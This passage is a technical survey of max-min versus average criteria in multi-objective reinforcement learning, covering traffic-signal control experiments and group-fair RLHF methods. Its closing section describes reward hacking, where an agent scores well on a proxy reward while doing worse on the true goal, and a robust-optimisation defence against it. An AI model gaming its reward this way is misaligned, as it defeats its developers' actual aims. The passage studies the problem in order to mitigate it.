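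Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the choice between leaving probabilities out and assigning equal ones is a moral one, and that neither side has made a technical mistake. Leaving probabilities out expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity, while equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff, because the case for maximin is not compelling and the plain sum is only one of many functions that we might be morally required to maximise. Other candidates include proportional fairness and generalised Gini welfare.

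### Choosing without probabilities

Worst-case choice can also be defended without appealing to fairness. Harsanyi traces the maximin school to statisticians and economists such as Abraham Wald, who wanted a decision rule for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Maximin needs no probabilities, and its guarantee holds whatever the true state of the world is. Harsanyi says maximin was the leading view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, when its paradoxes led most theorists to favour expected utility.

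An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg later revived interest in alternatives. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because it would have to make both red and black less than 50% likely in the second urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), show what kind of rule fits such preferences. A person considers a set C of probability distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over C. Besides standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, the result needs two axioms:

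- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options in the same proportion with a third that has the same outcome in every state doesn't change which is better.

The usual independence axiom, which leads to expected utility, allows the third option to be anything. The weaker version permits hedging. In the two-action example, the max-min policy hedges when the designer doesn't know which reward is the true goal and C contains every weight vector.

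The axioms don't determine how large C should be. If it contains only equal weights, the rule is the average, and if it contains all weights, the rule is max-min. Generalised Gini welfare lies between the two. Using a smaller set also partly addresses Harsanyi's complaint about remote possibilities, since the designer can leave out weights too implausible to matter.

### When the parties are objectives

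Whether these arguments carry over to reinforcement learning depends on what the objectives represent. If each objective stands for a person or a group, the moral arguments on both sides apply. If it stands for a road, the relevant interests are those of the drivers. *LEMUR* learns from several "teachers" with different preferences and reports generalised Gini welfare only as a diagnostic. It regards the choice of welfare function and the treatment of the worst-off teacher as normative questions and leaves them to future work.

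Unlike people, helpfulness and safety cannot be treated unfairly, so Kant's principle gives no reason to protect either objective for its own sake. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that maximising the sum and maximising the minimum are equivalent when there is only one utility. A designer who can combine helpfulness and safety into one utility function therefore doesn't also have to decide what is fair between them. That function may still penalise very unsafe answers heavily, but the reason would be the harm to users.

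Harsanyi's assumption of equal probabilities is also harder to justify for objectives than for people, because the number of objectives, unlike the number of people, depends on how the designer lists them. If the designer of the two-action example lists the second objective five times, the policy that maximises the equal-weight average switches from always choosing A to always choosing B, while the max-min policy stays at p = 1/5.

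The argument from unknown probabilities carries over best, because it doesn't depend on there being different people. It applies directly when the K rewards are competing guesses about what the designer wants. But letting the adversary choose any weights assumes that the designer can't rule out caring about only one of the rewards. Developers of a language model usually know that they want both helpfulness and safety, which justifies a smaller set of weights. In the two-action example, a designer who is sure that the first objective's weight is above 0.2 should always choose A, even under a worst-case rule.

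## Experiments on control tasks

Park et al. and Byeon et al. both test their algorithms on a simulated four-road junction. The score is the lowest expected return. Waiting times count as negative rewards, so a score closer to zero is better.

### Learned weights at a busy junction

In Park and colleagues' 2024 traffic-signal test, four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west. Every 30 seconds the agent picks one of four signal phases, such as a green light for north–south traffic that is going straight or turning right. It observes the current phase and, for each incoming lane, the number of vehicles and how many are almost stationary. An episode lasts 300 decisions, and training lasts 100,000.

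The max-min algorithm scored −1455 over the last 32 episodes and five training runs with different random seeds. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, scored −2397 when trained on the average reward. A DQN variant that takes the minimum inside the expectation scored −1837. The four roads' returns had a standard deviation of 174.8 under the max-min algorithm and 937.2 under the average-reward DQN.

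The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The two busy roads, north and south, received 73% of the weight, compared with 50% under a plain average, although nobody had specified which roads were busy.

The max-min algorithm uses soft Q-learning, so it differs from DQN in its learning algorithm as well as its criterion. Park and colleagues ran a cleaner test, an ablation that switched off weight learning, left every weight at 0.25, and kept the rest of the algorithm. The gap between the north–south and east–west returns widened, and the results resembled those of the average-reward DQN. This is good evidence that the changing weights made returns more even across the roads, at least at this junction.

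Each objective is the total waiting time on a road, so equalising the totals doesn't necessarily equalise the waits of individual drivers. If the totals are equal and the north road carries four times as many cars as the east road, the average driver from the east waits four times as long as the average driver from the north. A quiet side road therefore becomes the worst objective only if its few drivers wait a very long time. A designer who wants to equalise drivers' waits would need to divide each total by the number of cars.

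### ERAM and ARAM at the junction

Byeon and colleagues use three versions of the junction. Base-4 has one objective per road and heavy traffic in both directions between north and south. In Asym-4, opposite directions have unequal flows, and the share of cars that turn depends on where they come from. Asym-16 has the same inflow as Asym-4 but 16 objectives, one per lane, and training on it lasts 200,000 steps instead of 100,000. Each score is an average over 32 episodes and five seeds.

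| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1160 | −2696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1681 | −3510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1731 | −3501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1838 | −3053 | −17,792 |
| Average-reward DQN | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

ARAM has the best score in all three scenarios and ERAM the second best. Compared with the average-reward DQN, ERAM shortens the worst discounted waiting time by 50% in Base-4, 36% in Asym-4 and 37% in Asym-16. ARAM improves on ERAM by 16% in Base-4 and 13% in Asym-16, but only 1% in Asym-4.

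Scores in Asym-4 and Asym-16 are not comparable, probably because the two scenarios use different reward units. Averaging over 16 lanes ranks policies in the same order as averaging over four roads, so the average-reward DQN should learn a similar policy in both. A lane's waiting time can't exceed that of its road, so the DQN's worst lane should not score much worse than its worst road. Instead, the worst lane scores more than six times as badly.

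The average-reward baseline is a DQN, while ERAM and ARAM use PPO, so their advantage over it could come from the criterion, the learning algorithm or both. GGF-PPO is a closer comparison because it also uses PPO, but it puts all the weight on the objective that is currently worst. ERAM's worst waiting time is 20% to 22% shorter than GGF-PPO's in every scenario. This consistent gap supports spreading the weight and changing it gradually, but it is little evidence for max-min over the average, since ERAM and GGF-PPO both aim to raise the minimum. PPO with equal, fixed weights would test max-min against the average more directly, and it would require only switching off ERAM's weight update.

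PPO isn't always better than DQN, either. GGF-DQN beats GGF-PPO in both asymmetric scenarios and comes within 3% of ERAM in Asym-16, although it optimises a different criterion from ERAM.

Equal weights are also a weak form of the average-case approach. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) notes that most multi-objective work on traffic signals combines the objectives in a weighted sum, often after extensive tuning. A stronger baseline would use tuned weights, or hold the learned weights of 0.43, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.12 constant from the start. If constant learned weights did as well as the full algorithm, the benefit would come from finding good weights and not from continuing to adjust them.

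Another approach is to add a penalty for unfairness to an ordinary reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) penalises uneven queues and reports up to an 86% reduction in the worst starvation, meaning long periods in which some traffic cannot move. Average waits were also 11% to 40% shorter than with one earlier method. These results cannot be compared directly with ERAM's because the road networks differ and the policy has several other new components. They suggest that fairer control need not lengthen the average wait, and that a fairness penalty would be a worthwhile baseline.

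### Noise, seeds and tuning

The main traffic scores have no error bars, so small differences, such as the 36 points between ARAM and ERAM in Asym-4, are hard to judge. The average-reward DQN gives a rough idea of how much results can vary. It scores −2774 in Base-4 but −2397 in the 2024 paper, apparently with the same traffic pattern. This 377-point difference is larger than the 227 points between ARAM and ERAM in Base-4, and it could reflect random variation or a change in the implementation.

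The order of averaging also affects the score. Byeon and colleagues take the minimum return across objectives for each seed and then average over seeds, whereas Park and colleagues average each objective's return over seeds and then take the minimum. Suppose that, in the two-action example, one training run produces a policy that always chooses A and another produces a policy that always chooses B. Each policy has a minimum of 0, but their average return is (2, 0.5), so Park and colleagues' order would give a score of 0.5. Byeon and colleagues' order is more informative for a designer who will deploy one trained policy.

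Averaging over seeds first can only raise a score or leave it the same. It changes several of the traffic results:

| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1140 | −2589 | −14,399 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2568 | −15,259 |
| Park and colleagues | −1455 | −3510 | −17,754 |
| GGF-PPO | −1603 | −3094 | −19,569 |
| GGF-DQN | −1838 | −2670 | −16,477 |
| Average-reward DQN | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

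ERAM now beats ARAM in Asym-4, and GGF-DQN is only about 4% behind. In Asym-16, the 2024 algorithm's score improves by a quarter, which puts it ahead of GGF-PPO. This improvement means different lanes were worst in different training runs and the errors partly cancelled. ARAM and ERAM still take the first two places in every scenario, so the main ranking does not depend on this choice.

Tuning is another reason for caution. Byeon and colleagues chose the settings of ERAM and ARAM separately for each scenario, by validation performance. The options they list allow 63 combinations for the weight update and 48 for PPO. Their tables of settings cover only ERAM and ARAM, so it is unclear whether the baselines were tuned as thoroughly. If they were not, ERAM and ARAM had more chances of a good result.

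### What the ERAM ablation varies

Byeon and colleagues also test how the results depend on the adversary's step size λ and the parameter β, which controls how much of the current weights carries over to the next step. They report that ERAM's results don't vary much unless β is near 0, where the new weights hardly depend on the old ones. They treat this as a test of moving the weights gradually.

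Changing β with λ held constant also changes the weight entropy coefficient τ_w, because β = 1/(1 + λτ_w). At β = 0.01, the tested values of λ correspond to a τ_w between 330 and 99,000. At β = 0.99, the range is about 0.03 to 10. With τ_w at 99,000, the adversary keeps the weights almost equal even when returns differ by thousands. Poor results near β = 0 could therefore come from sudden changes in the weights, weights that are too even, or both. Separating these causes would require varying β while holding τ_w constant.

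ARAM behaves differently because a large τ_w pulls its weights towards the reference vector, which depends on the worst objective. ARAM is sensitive when β is near 1, where the reference vector has almost no influence. In Asym-16, it worked best with β = 0.01 and τ_w = 495, so gradual movement of the weights cannot explain its success there. The reference vector probably contributes.

The traffic experiments reveal little about regularising the policy with entropy, because Byeon and colleagues keep the entropy coefficient near zero throughout. The agent's policy is still random during training, because PPO uses a random policy even without an entropy bonus.

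### Animals, a robot arm and a maze

Byeon and colleagues report the lowest return in three other environments, after 100,000 training steps in each.

| Method | Species conservation | Reacher | Four-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | 31 | 25.27 | 1.80 |
| ERAM | 27 | 25.13 | 1.56 |
| Park and colleagues | 27 | 23.54 | 1.02 |
| GGF-PPO | 27 | 24.32 | 1.47 |
| GGF-DQN | 22 | 23.90 | 0.02 |
| Average-reward DQN | 4 | 22.44 | 0.12 |

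Species conservation has the clearest conflict between objectives. The agent manages sea otters, which are endangered, and the abalone they eat, and each species' population is an objective. Park and colleagues report returns of (27, 38) for their max-min algorithm, (22, 29) for the DQN that takes the minimum inside the expectation, and (4, 87) for the average-reward DQN. The average-reward DQN performed well on its own criterion, with a mean of 45.5 against the max-min algorithm's 32.5, but it sacrificed one species for the other. One would expect this pattern if the criterion, rather than poor learning, caused the difference.

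ERAM, GGF-PPO and the 2024 algorithm all score 27 in this environment, so the results don't favour ERAM over the older methods. Siddique and colleagues use the same environment to test learners that prepare a fair policy for many possible weightings. Their learners achieved fairer results than PCN, an existing method for learning many trade-offs at once, which did worst.

In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm receives one reward for each of four targets. The reward for target i is 1 − 4‖x − t_i‖², where x is the position of the arm's tip and t_i that of the target. The average of the four rewards is

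1 − 4(‖x − m‖² + v),

where m is the mean position of the targets and v is their mean squared distance from it. An agent that maximises the average should therefore move the tip to m. If the targets are arranged symmetrically around m, all four rewards are equal there, so m is the best position under max-min as well. The two criteria then agree on where the arm should go, and differences in score mostly reflect how well each algorithm learns to get there. The scores are also close together, with the best only 13% above the worst.

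Four-Room has a similar problem. In the 2024 version, the only Pareto optimal result is (1, 3), which requires collecting every item, so an ideal average-maximiser would also collect them all. Park and colleagues' average-reward DQN reached (0.76, 2.56), so it fell short on average reward, which it was trained to maximise. Its lower minimum is evidence of slower learning. The max-min algorithm learned this maze well, reaching (0.96, 2.88), but neither result tests whether maximising the minimum is a better criterion than maximising the average.

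The DQN that took the minimum inside the expectation did even worse, at (0.64, 0.60). Park and colleagues explain that if the network's estimates start at zero, the minimum rises above zero only after the agent has found both types of item, which rarely happens early in training. Until then, the network gets no useful signal. A weighted sum rewards the first item of either type, which is a practical reason to average before taking the minimum.

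ARAM's minimum of 1.80 would be impossible with only one item of the first type, so Byeon and colleagues must have used a different map. If 200 steps are enough to collect every item, their version also has a single best result. The average-reward DQN's score of 0.12 would then again suggest that it failed to learn.

### Training time and memory

ERAM trains about three times as fast as the 2024 algorithm. Byeon and colleagues report average training times of 111 minutes for ERAM and 346 for the 2024 algorithm in Base-4, 87 and 241 in Asym-4, and 356 and 1,125 in Asym-16, all on the same hardware. ARAM and GGF-PPO take about as long as ERAM, so the improved weight update adds almost no training time to PPO.

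The 2024 algorithm's 20 network copies may not cause the whole difference. Park and colleagues timed their method with and without weight learning and found that weight learning added about 5 seconds to a traffic episode, raising the time from 60.3 to 65.4 seconds. It also added about 5 seconds in species conservation, where the simulation is much faster and the time rose from 1.3 to 6.7 seconds. The 5 seconds added in traffic are too few to explain a threefold gap. The two papers also used different processors, and ERAM replaces soft Q-learning with PPO, which updates its networks less often in these experiments.

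ERAM also needs about 95% fewer parameters for each weight update, with 13,704 instead of 274,084 in the four-objective scenarios and 14,484 instead of 274,096 in Asym-16. The larger numbers come from 20 copies of a small Q-network and 20 of its target network, a slowly changing version that stabilises training. At four bytes per parameter, 274,084 parameters take up about 1 MB, so the saving makes little practical difference at a simulated junction. It would matter for a network with billions of parameters, because few designers would have enough memory for 20 copies.

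### Choosing which task to practise

Corrado and colleagues tested a regularised adversary on a larger set of problems. In their method, DRATS, the adversary sets how often a single agent trains on each of many tasks. It bases this on the gap between the agent's return and a reference return, usually the best seen so far on that task. DRATS divides each gap by the difference between the reference return and a random policy's return, which puts the tasks on a common scale. It therefore minimises the largest normalised regret, with a KL penalty on uneven training across tasks.

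The experiments compare DRATS with practising every task equally and with other rules for choosing tasks. The tests include MuJoCo6, in which six simulated bodies learn to move, and MT10 and MT50, which contain 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks. DRATS had the highest average return on all three, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks.

In MuJoCo6, the methods performed similarly on four tasks, but only DRATS learned the other two, Ant and Humanoid. DRATS spent 40% to 70% of its practice on Ant during the first 50 million steps, while the other adaptive methods spent about 30% on Ant for most of training and made no progress on that task. In MT10, DRATS exceeded the final return of uniform practice on three hard tasks within 6 million steps. In MT50, it practised hard tasks, such as disassembling an object, two to three times as often as the other methods.

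Under one of the competing rules, the agent trains only on the unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and drops a task once its return passes a threshold. After the agent dropped several robot-arm tasks, its performance on them collapsed and it had to relearn them. This resembles the cycling in the two-action example when the agent trains only on whichever objective is worst.

Tests on a small grid world with four tasks support a smooth, slow adversary. DRATS learned fastest with an inverse temperature of 8, which corresponds to a τ_w of 0.125 for gaps between 0 and 1, though values from 2 to 16 gave nearly the same results. Lower values made practice too uniform, and higher values gave the easier tasks too little. DRATS also learned faster when the practice frequencies changed more slowly. Corrado and colleagues attribute this partly to small batches, which may contain no attempts at a solved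 task. The task's estimated return then falls to zero, and it appears to need practice again.

The grid world also shows an important difference between DRATS and ERAM. Corrado and colleagues tested a version that practised every task equally often but multiplied each task's return by the adversary's weight. In expectation, this gives the agent the same training signal as DRATS, but it learned much more slowly than DRATS and also more slowly than uniform practice with equal weights. Harder tasks need more data to estimate how to improve with the same accuracy, in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4 across the four tasks. Increasing a hard task's weight does not supply that data, and the lower weight on easy tasks slows progress that would have helped with the hard ones.

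ERAM cannot redirect practice in this way. At a junction, every step produces a reward for every road, so the adversary can change only how much each reward counts. The version of DRATS that did worse than uniform practice is therefore the one that most resembles ERAM. That result doesn't refute ERAM, because the grid-world tasks hardly conflict. The agent knows which task it is doing and can eventually solve all four, so an ideal average-maximiser would solve them too. In the grid world, the weights could only speed up or slow down learning, whereas at a junction they also determine the final compromise between the roads.

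The convergence theorem for DRATS also applies only to averages over training, not to the final policy. If the agent learns well enough against any sequence of practice frequencies, the largest of the tasks' average gaps over T rounds approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T.

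## Training language models for several groups or reward models

Developers usually fit a language model to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune the model on good example answers, which gives a reference policy π_ref. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally, they train the language model, often with PPO, to maximise

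E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. A whole answer counts as one action, so there are no later states to discount. The KL penalty replaces plain entropy, which would favour all strings of text equally, although most of them are nonsense. For a given reward, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ).

### What pooling averages

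Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the annotators fall into groups, and group u supplies a share η_u of the comparisons and prefers y₁ with probability p_u. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the single reward model that best fits the pooled data predicts that y₁ is preferred with probability Σ_u η_u p_u, the average of the groups' probabilities weighted by their shares of the data.

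Pooling comparisons can rank answers differently from averaging the groups' rewards, so it can mislead a designer who cares about the average as well as one who cares about the minimum. Suppose A and B in the two-action example are answers, and the payoffs are divided by four, so that group 1 gets 1 from A and group 2 gets 0.25 from B. If group 2 makes up 60% of annotators, A has the higher average utility, 0.4 against 0.15. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, B wins 60% of comparisons, and the pooled reward model ranks B first. If people instead choose A with probability σ(utility of A − utility of B), A wins about 56% of comparisons, because group 1's stronger preference makes its choices more consistent.

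To measure the effect on a minority, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with conflicting tastes. They varied the ratio of the groups and tested how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
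| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the groups are equal in size, neither is at a clear disadvantage. At a ratio of only 2 to 1, the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that averaging preferences is procedurally unfair, because a group loses influence just because it is small. They used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted preferences correctly 56.2% of the time for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst-served. Training a separate model on each of three clusters of raters raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

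However, the experiment is weak evidence about minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority, but they created three groups of 20 raters each, so group size can't easily explain the gap. The single model also did worse than chance overall, which suggests that a simple logistic regression on text embeddings was a poor fit for conflicting tastes. Gopinadh and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues provide better evidence that group size matters, because they varied the ratio between groups.

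### One reward model per group

MaxMin-RLHF keeps the groups' rewards separate and maximises

min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group is worst off under a given policy. If group membership is unknown, the method alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices and retraining each model on the annotators assigned to it. In the final stage, each PPO update uses the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average. This is the same hard switching as in GGF-PPO, with no weight entropy, so the earlier concerns about cycling apply.

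Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. The idea is easiest to see with two groups, u and v. The pooled prediction differs from group u's own preferences by

η_u p_u + η_v p_v − p_u = (1 − η_u)(p_v − p_u).

If one of two groups supplies 20% of the data, its error is 80% of the disagreement between them, and the other group's error is 20%. The theorem converts this error into a lower bound on the reward group u loses compared with a policy trained for it alone. The bound increases with the group's distinctiveness and decreases with its share of the data.

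The theorem shows that a policy trained on pooled preferences can't be ideal for a distinctive group. That is a reason to be dissatisfied with pooling, but it doesn't establish that max-min is better, because no shared policy can be ideal for two groups whose best policies differ. In the two-action example, the max-min policy gives both objectives 0.8, although their best attainable values are 4 and 1.

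The case for max-min therefore depends on the experiments. In the first, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2 generated positive but long reviews when trained on the pooled reward, and positive, short ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. These two preferences hardly conflict, since a review can easily satisfy both.

The larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's by each group's standards.

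| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1 : 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10 : 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The second number in each cell is the win rate, in per cent, for the group that is the minority at 10 : 1. MaxMin-RLHF raised this rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10 : 1 baseline without lowering the majority's. However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1 : 1 baseline is the fairer comparison. Over that baseline, this group gained 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains could easily be noise.

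### When the minority supplies little data

The balanced data also don't show what happens when the minority is small, which is when pooling does the most harm. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different proportions and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% to serve the two groups about equally well. With a smaller minority, a reward model trained only on that group's comparisons has too little data to learn from.

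Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, uses the fact that groups often agree about some things. Each answer has a vector of features φ(x, y), taken from a language model, and the reward for group u is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · Bw_u.

The columns of the matrix B represent K traits, such as brevity or correctness, and the method learns them from everyone's comparisons. Only the weights w_u, which measure how much group u cares about each trait, are specific to the group. If the groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

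Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for each group's reward that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, N, rather than the group's own share, N_u. For a minority of 1%, the bound would be about ten times smaller than one based on N_u, because such errors typically shrink with the square root of the sample size. The claim is too strong, because it would apply even to a group with almost no comparisons, whose weights w_u the data could not determine. The majority's data can help the model recognise brevity but cannot show how much the minority values it. A correct bound would presumably need another term that depends on K and N_u.

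They tested the method on film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved word problems. Both groups gave 20% weight to correctness, but the majority otherwise wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. The table gives the minority's average score on the film-review and mathematics tasks.

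| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helps most when the minority is small. In mathematics, separate reward models do better once the minority reaches 15%, perhaps because K shared traits can't fully describe what the minority wants. The fall in MaxMin's score from 0.239 to 0.137 as the minority grows from 1% to 5% is hard to explain by the amount of data. It probably reflects variation between training runs that the reported error bars, of at most 0.004 in mathematics, don't capture. Both methods also score well below a max-min policy that uses the true rewards,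 so estimating rewards is a bigger obstacle here than optimising them.

Max-min is particularly sensitive to this kind of error. Suppose the estimated value for each group u is within δ_u of the truth for every policy. A policy that maximises the estimated average then falls short of the best average by at most 2Σ_u η_u δ_u, while one that maximises the estimated minimum can fall short of the best minimum by up to 2 max_u δ_u. If a 99% majority has an error of 0.01 and a 1% minority has an error of 0.1, the bound is about 0.022 for the average and 0.2 for the minimum.

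The difference arises because a population-weighted average gives the minority's reward model a weight of only 0.01, so its mistakes hardly matter. An adversary that raises this weight to 0.8 makes the same mistakes count 80 times as much. PPO then trains the model towards high-scoring answers, including those that the reward model overrates. The adversary can also pick the wrong group, because a noisy reward model may make a group look worst off when it isn't. A designer who adopts max-min therefore has good reason to collect extra comparisons from small groups before training.

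### Distortion, or how far preferences mislead about welfare

Another line of research asks whether preference-based training even serves the average user. Its measure is distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006 to compare voting rules. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to language models that must stay close to a reference policy. It is the worst-case value of the ratio

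best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy.

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the example with 60% of annotators in group 2, training on error-free choices selects B instead of A, so the distortion is 0.4/0.15 ≈ 2.67.

The bounds assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the user prefers a to b with probability σ(β(U(a) − U(b))). The number β (unrelated to the β in ERAM's update) measures how reliably choices follow utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report that if everyone receives answers from the same distribution, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is

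(β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10. The guarantee gets worse as choices become more reliable, because a mild preference looks the same as a strong one when choices are almost error-free. When β is small, σ(βd) is close to 1/2 + βd/4, so averaging choice probabilities amounts to averaging utilities, and ordinary RLHF should come close to maximising average welfare.

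Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound as the data grow. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, averaged over users. The proof compares the curve 2σ(βd) − 1, the expected wins minus losses for a utility gain of d, with two straight lines. For gains between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the chord that joins its endpoints. With L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, this leads to

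2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(Lu − ℓv)

for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1. Let u be a user's utility from the trained policy's answer and v that from the best policy's answer, and average over users. The left side is at least zero, because no policy beats the trained one, so L times the trained policy's welfare is at least ℓ times the best welfare. The ratio L/ℓ is the bound above.

A model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group in a list, including groups that overlap. Their method, GLHF, uses what the system knows about a user, such as settings or saved instructions, to determine the user's groups, and then combines the distributions of answers it has learned for those groups, so the result can differ between users. The error depends only logarithmically on the number of groups. The comparison error for a group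 that makes up a fraction p_k of users shrinks like 1/√(Tp_k) after T comparisons, so a group with 1% of users needs about 100 times as much total data to reach the same accuracy as the whole population.

Brodkey and colleagues compared NLHF and GLHF using people's ratings of four coffees. Every group they evaluated did better under GLHF, and the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The training comparisons were simulated from the ratings, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer.

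GLHF removes part of the conflict that max-min is meant to settle. If the system in the two-action example can tell the groups apart, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and both get their best value. Max-min remains relevant when everyone has to get the same answer or the system can't observe a user's group. A system may learn from an account setting that someone likes short answers, but a policy on dangerous requests probably has to be the same for all users.

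### Who defines the groups, and are their rewards comparable?

These methods define groups differently. MaxMin-RLHF can infer them from annotators' choices, but the designer must decide how many there are. SharedRep-RLHF assumes the groups are known, and GLHF needs a list of them before training. If the designer chooses two groups when there are three, two will share a reward model, and the preferences of the smaller one may again be outweighed. Inferring groups also requires several comparisons from each person, whereas GLHF needs only one because it uses other information about the user. Clustering can also be inaccurate. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.443 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

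Under max-min, any group that is defined gains influence over the result, whatever its size. The method is meant to protect neglected minorities this way, but it would give the same protection to a group of a few annotators with extreme or harmful preferences. The designer therefore has to decide which preferences deserve protection.

Comparing the groups' rewards is harder still, because comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward. Adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change anyone's predicted choices, but it can change which group is worst off, and therefore the max-min policy. The designer can't determine the right constant by collecting more of these comparisons.

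This also creates a problem for the theory of SharedRep-RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy, proportional to π_ref exp(r_u/τ), has the highest entropy. Adding a constant to r_u leaves that policy and its entropy unchanged, but can turn the worst-off group into the best-off one. So the statement doesn't hold for rewards in general, and their bound on the number of samples depends on it.

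One way to set the zero point is to subtract each group's average reward under the reference policy, so that the minimum is taken over improvements on that policy. The scale is still a problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group that picks one answer over another 90% of the time has a reward difference of log 9 ≈ 2.2 between them, and one that picks it 60% of the time has a difference of about 0.4. The smaller difference could come from weak preferences, careless annotators or disagreement within the group. This ambiguity doesn't arise in GLHF's welfare guarantee, which assumes that everyone has the same β and the same range of utilities.

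### Rival proxies for one goal

A designer may also have a single goal but doubt whether the reward captures it. Training can then lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward it trains on (the proxy) but does worse than the reference policy on the true goal. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst reward function that is plausible given the proxy. They count a reward function as plausible if its correlation with the proxy is r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

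The adversary's best choice has a simple formula. Scale every reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Each plausible reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some other function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses this function to penalise whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy. If the new policy has an average proxy reward of a, its worst-case reward is

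ra − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − a²).

Here χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. The policy is sure to beat the reference policy only if a² > (1 − r²)χ². At r = 0.4, a must exceed about 92% of χ, so almost all of the change in behaviour must directly raise the proxy reward. Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation doesn't limit the reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low.

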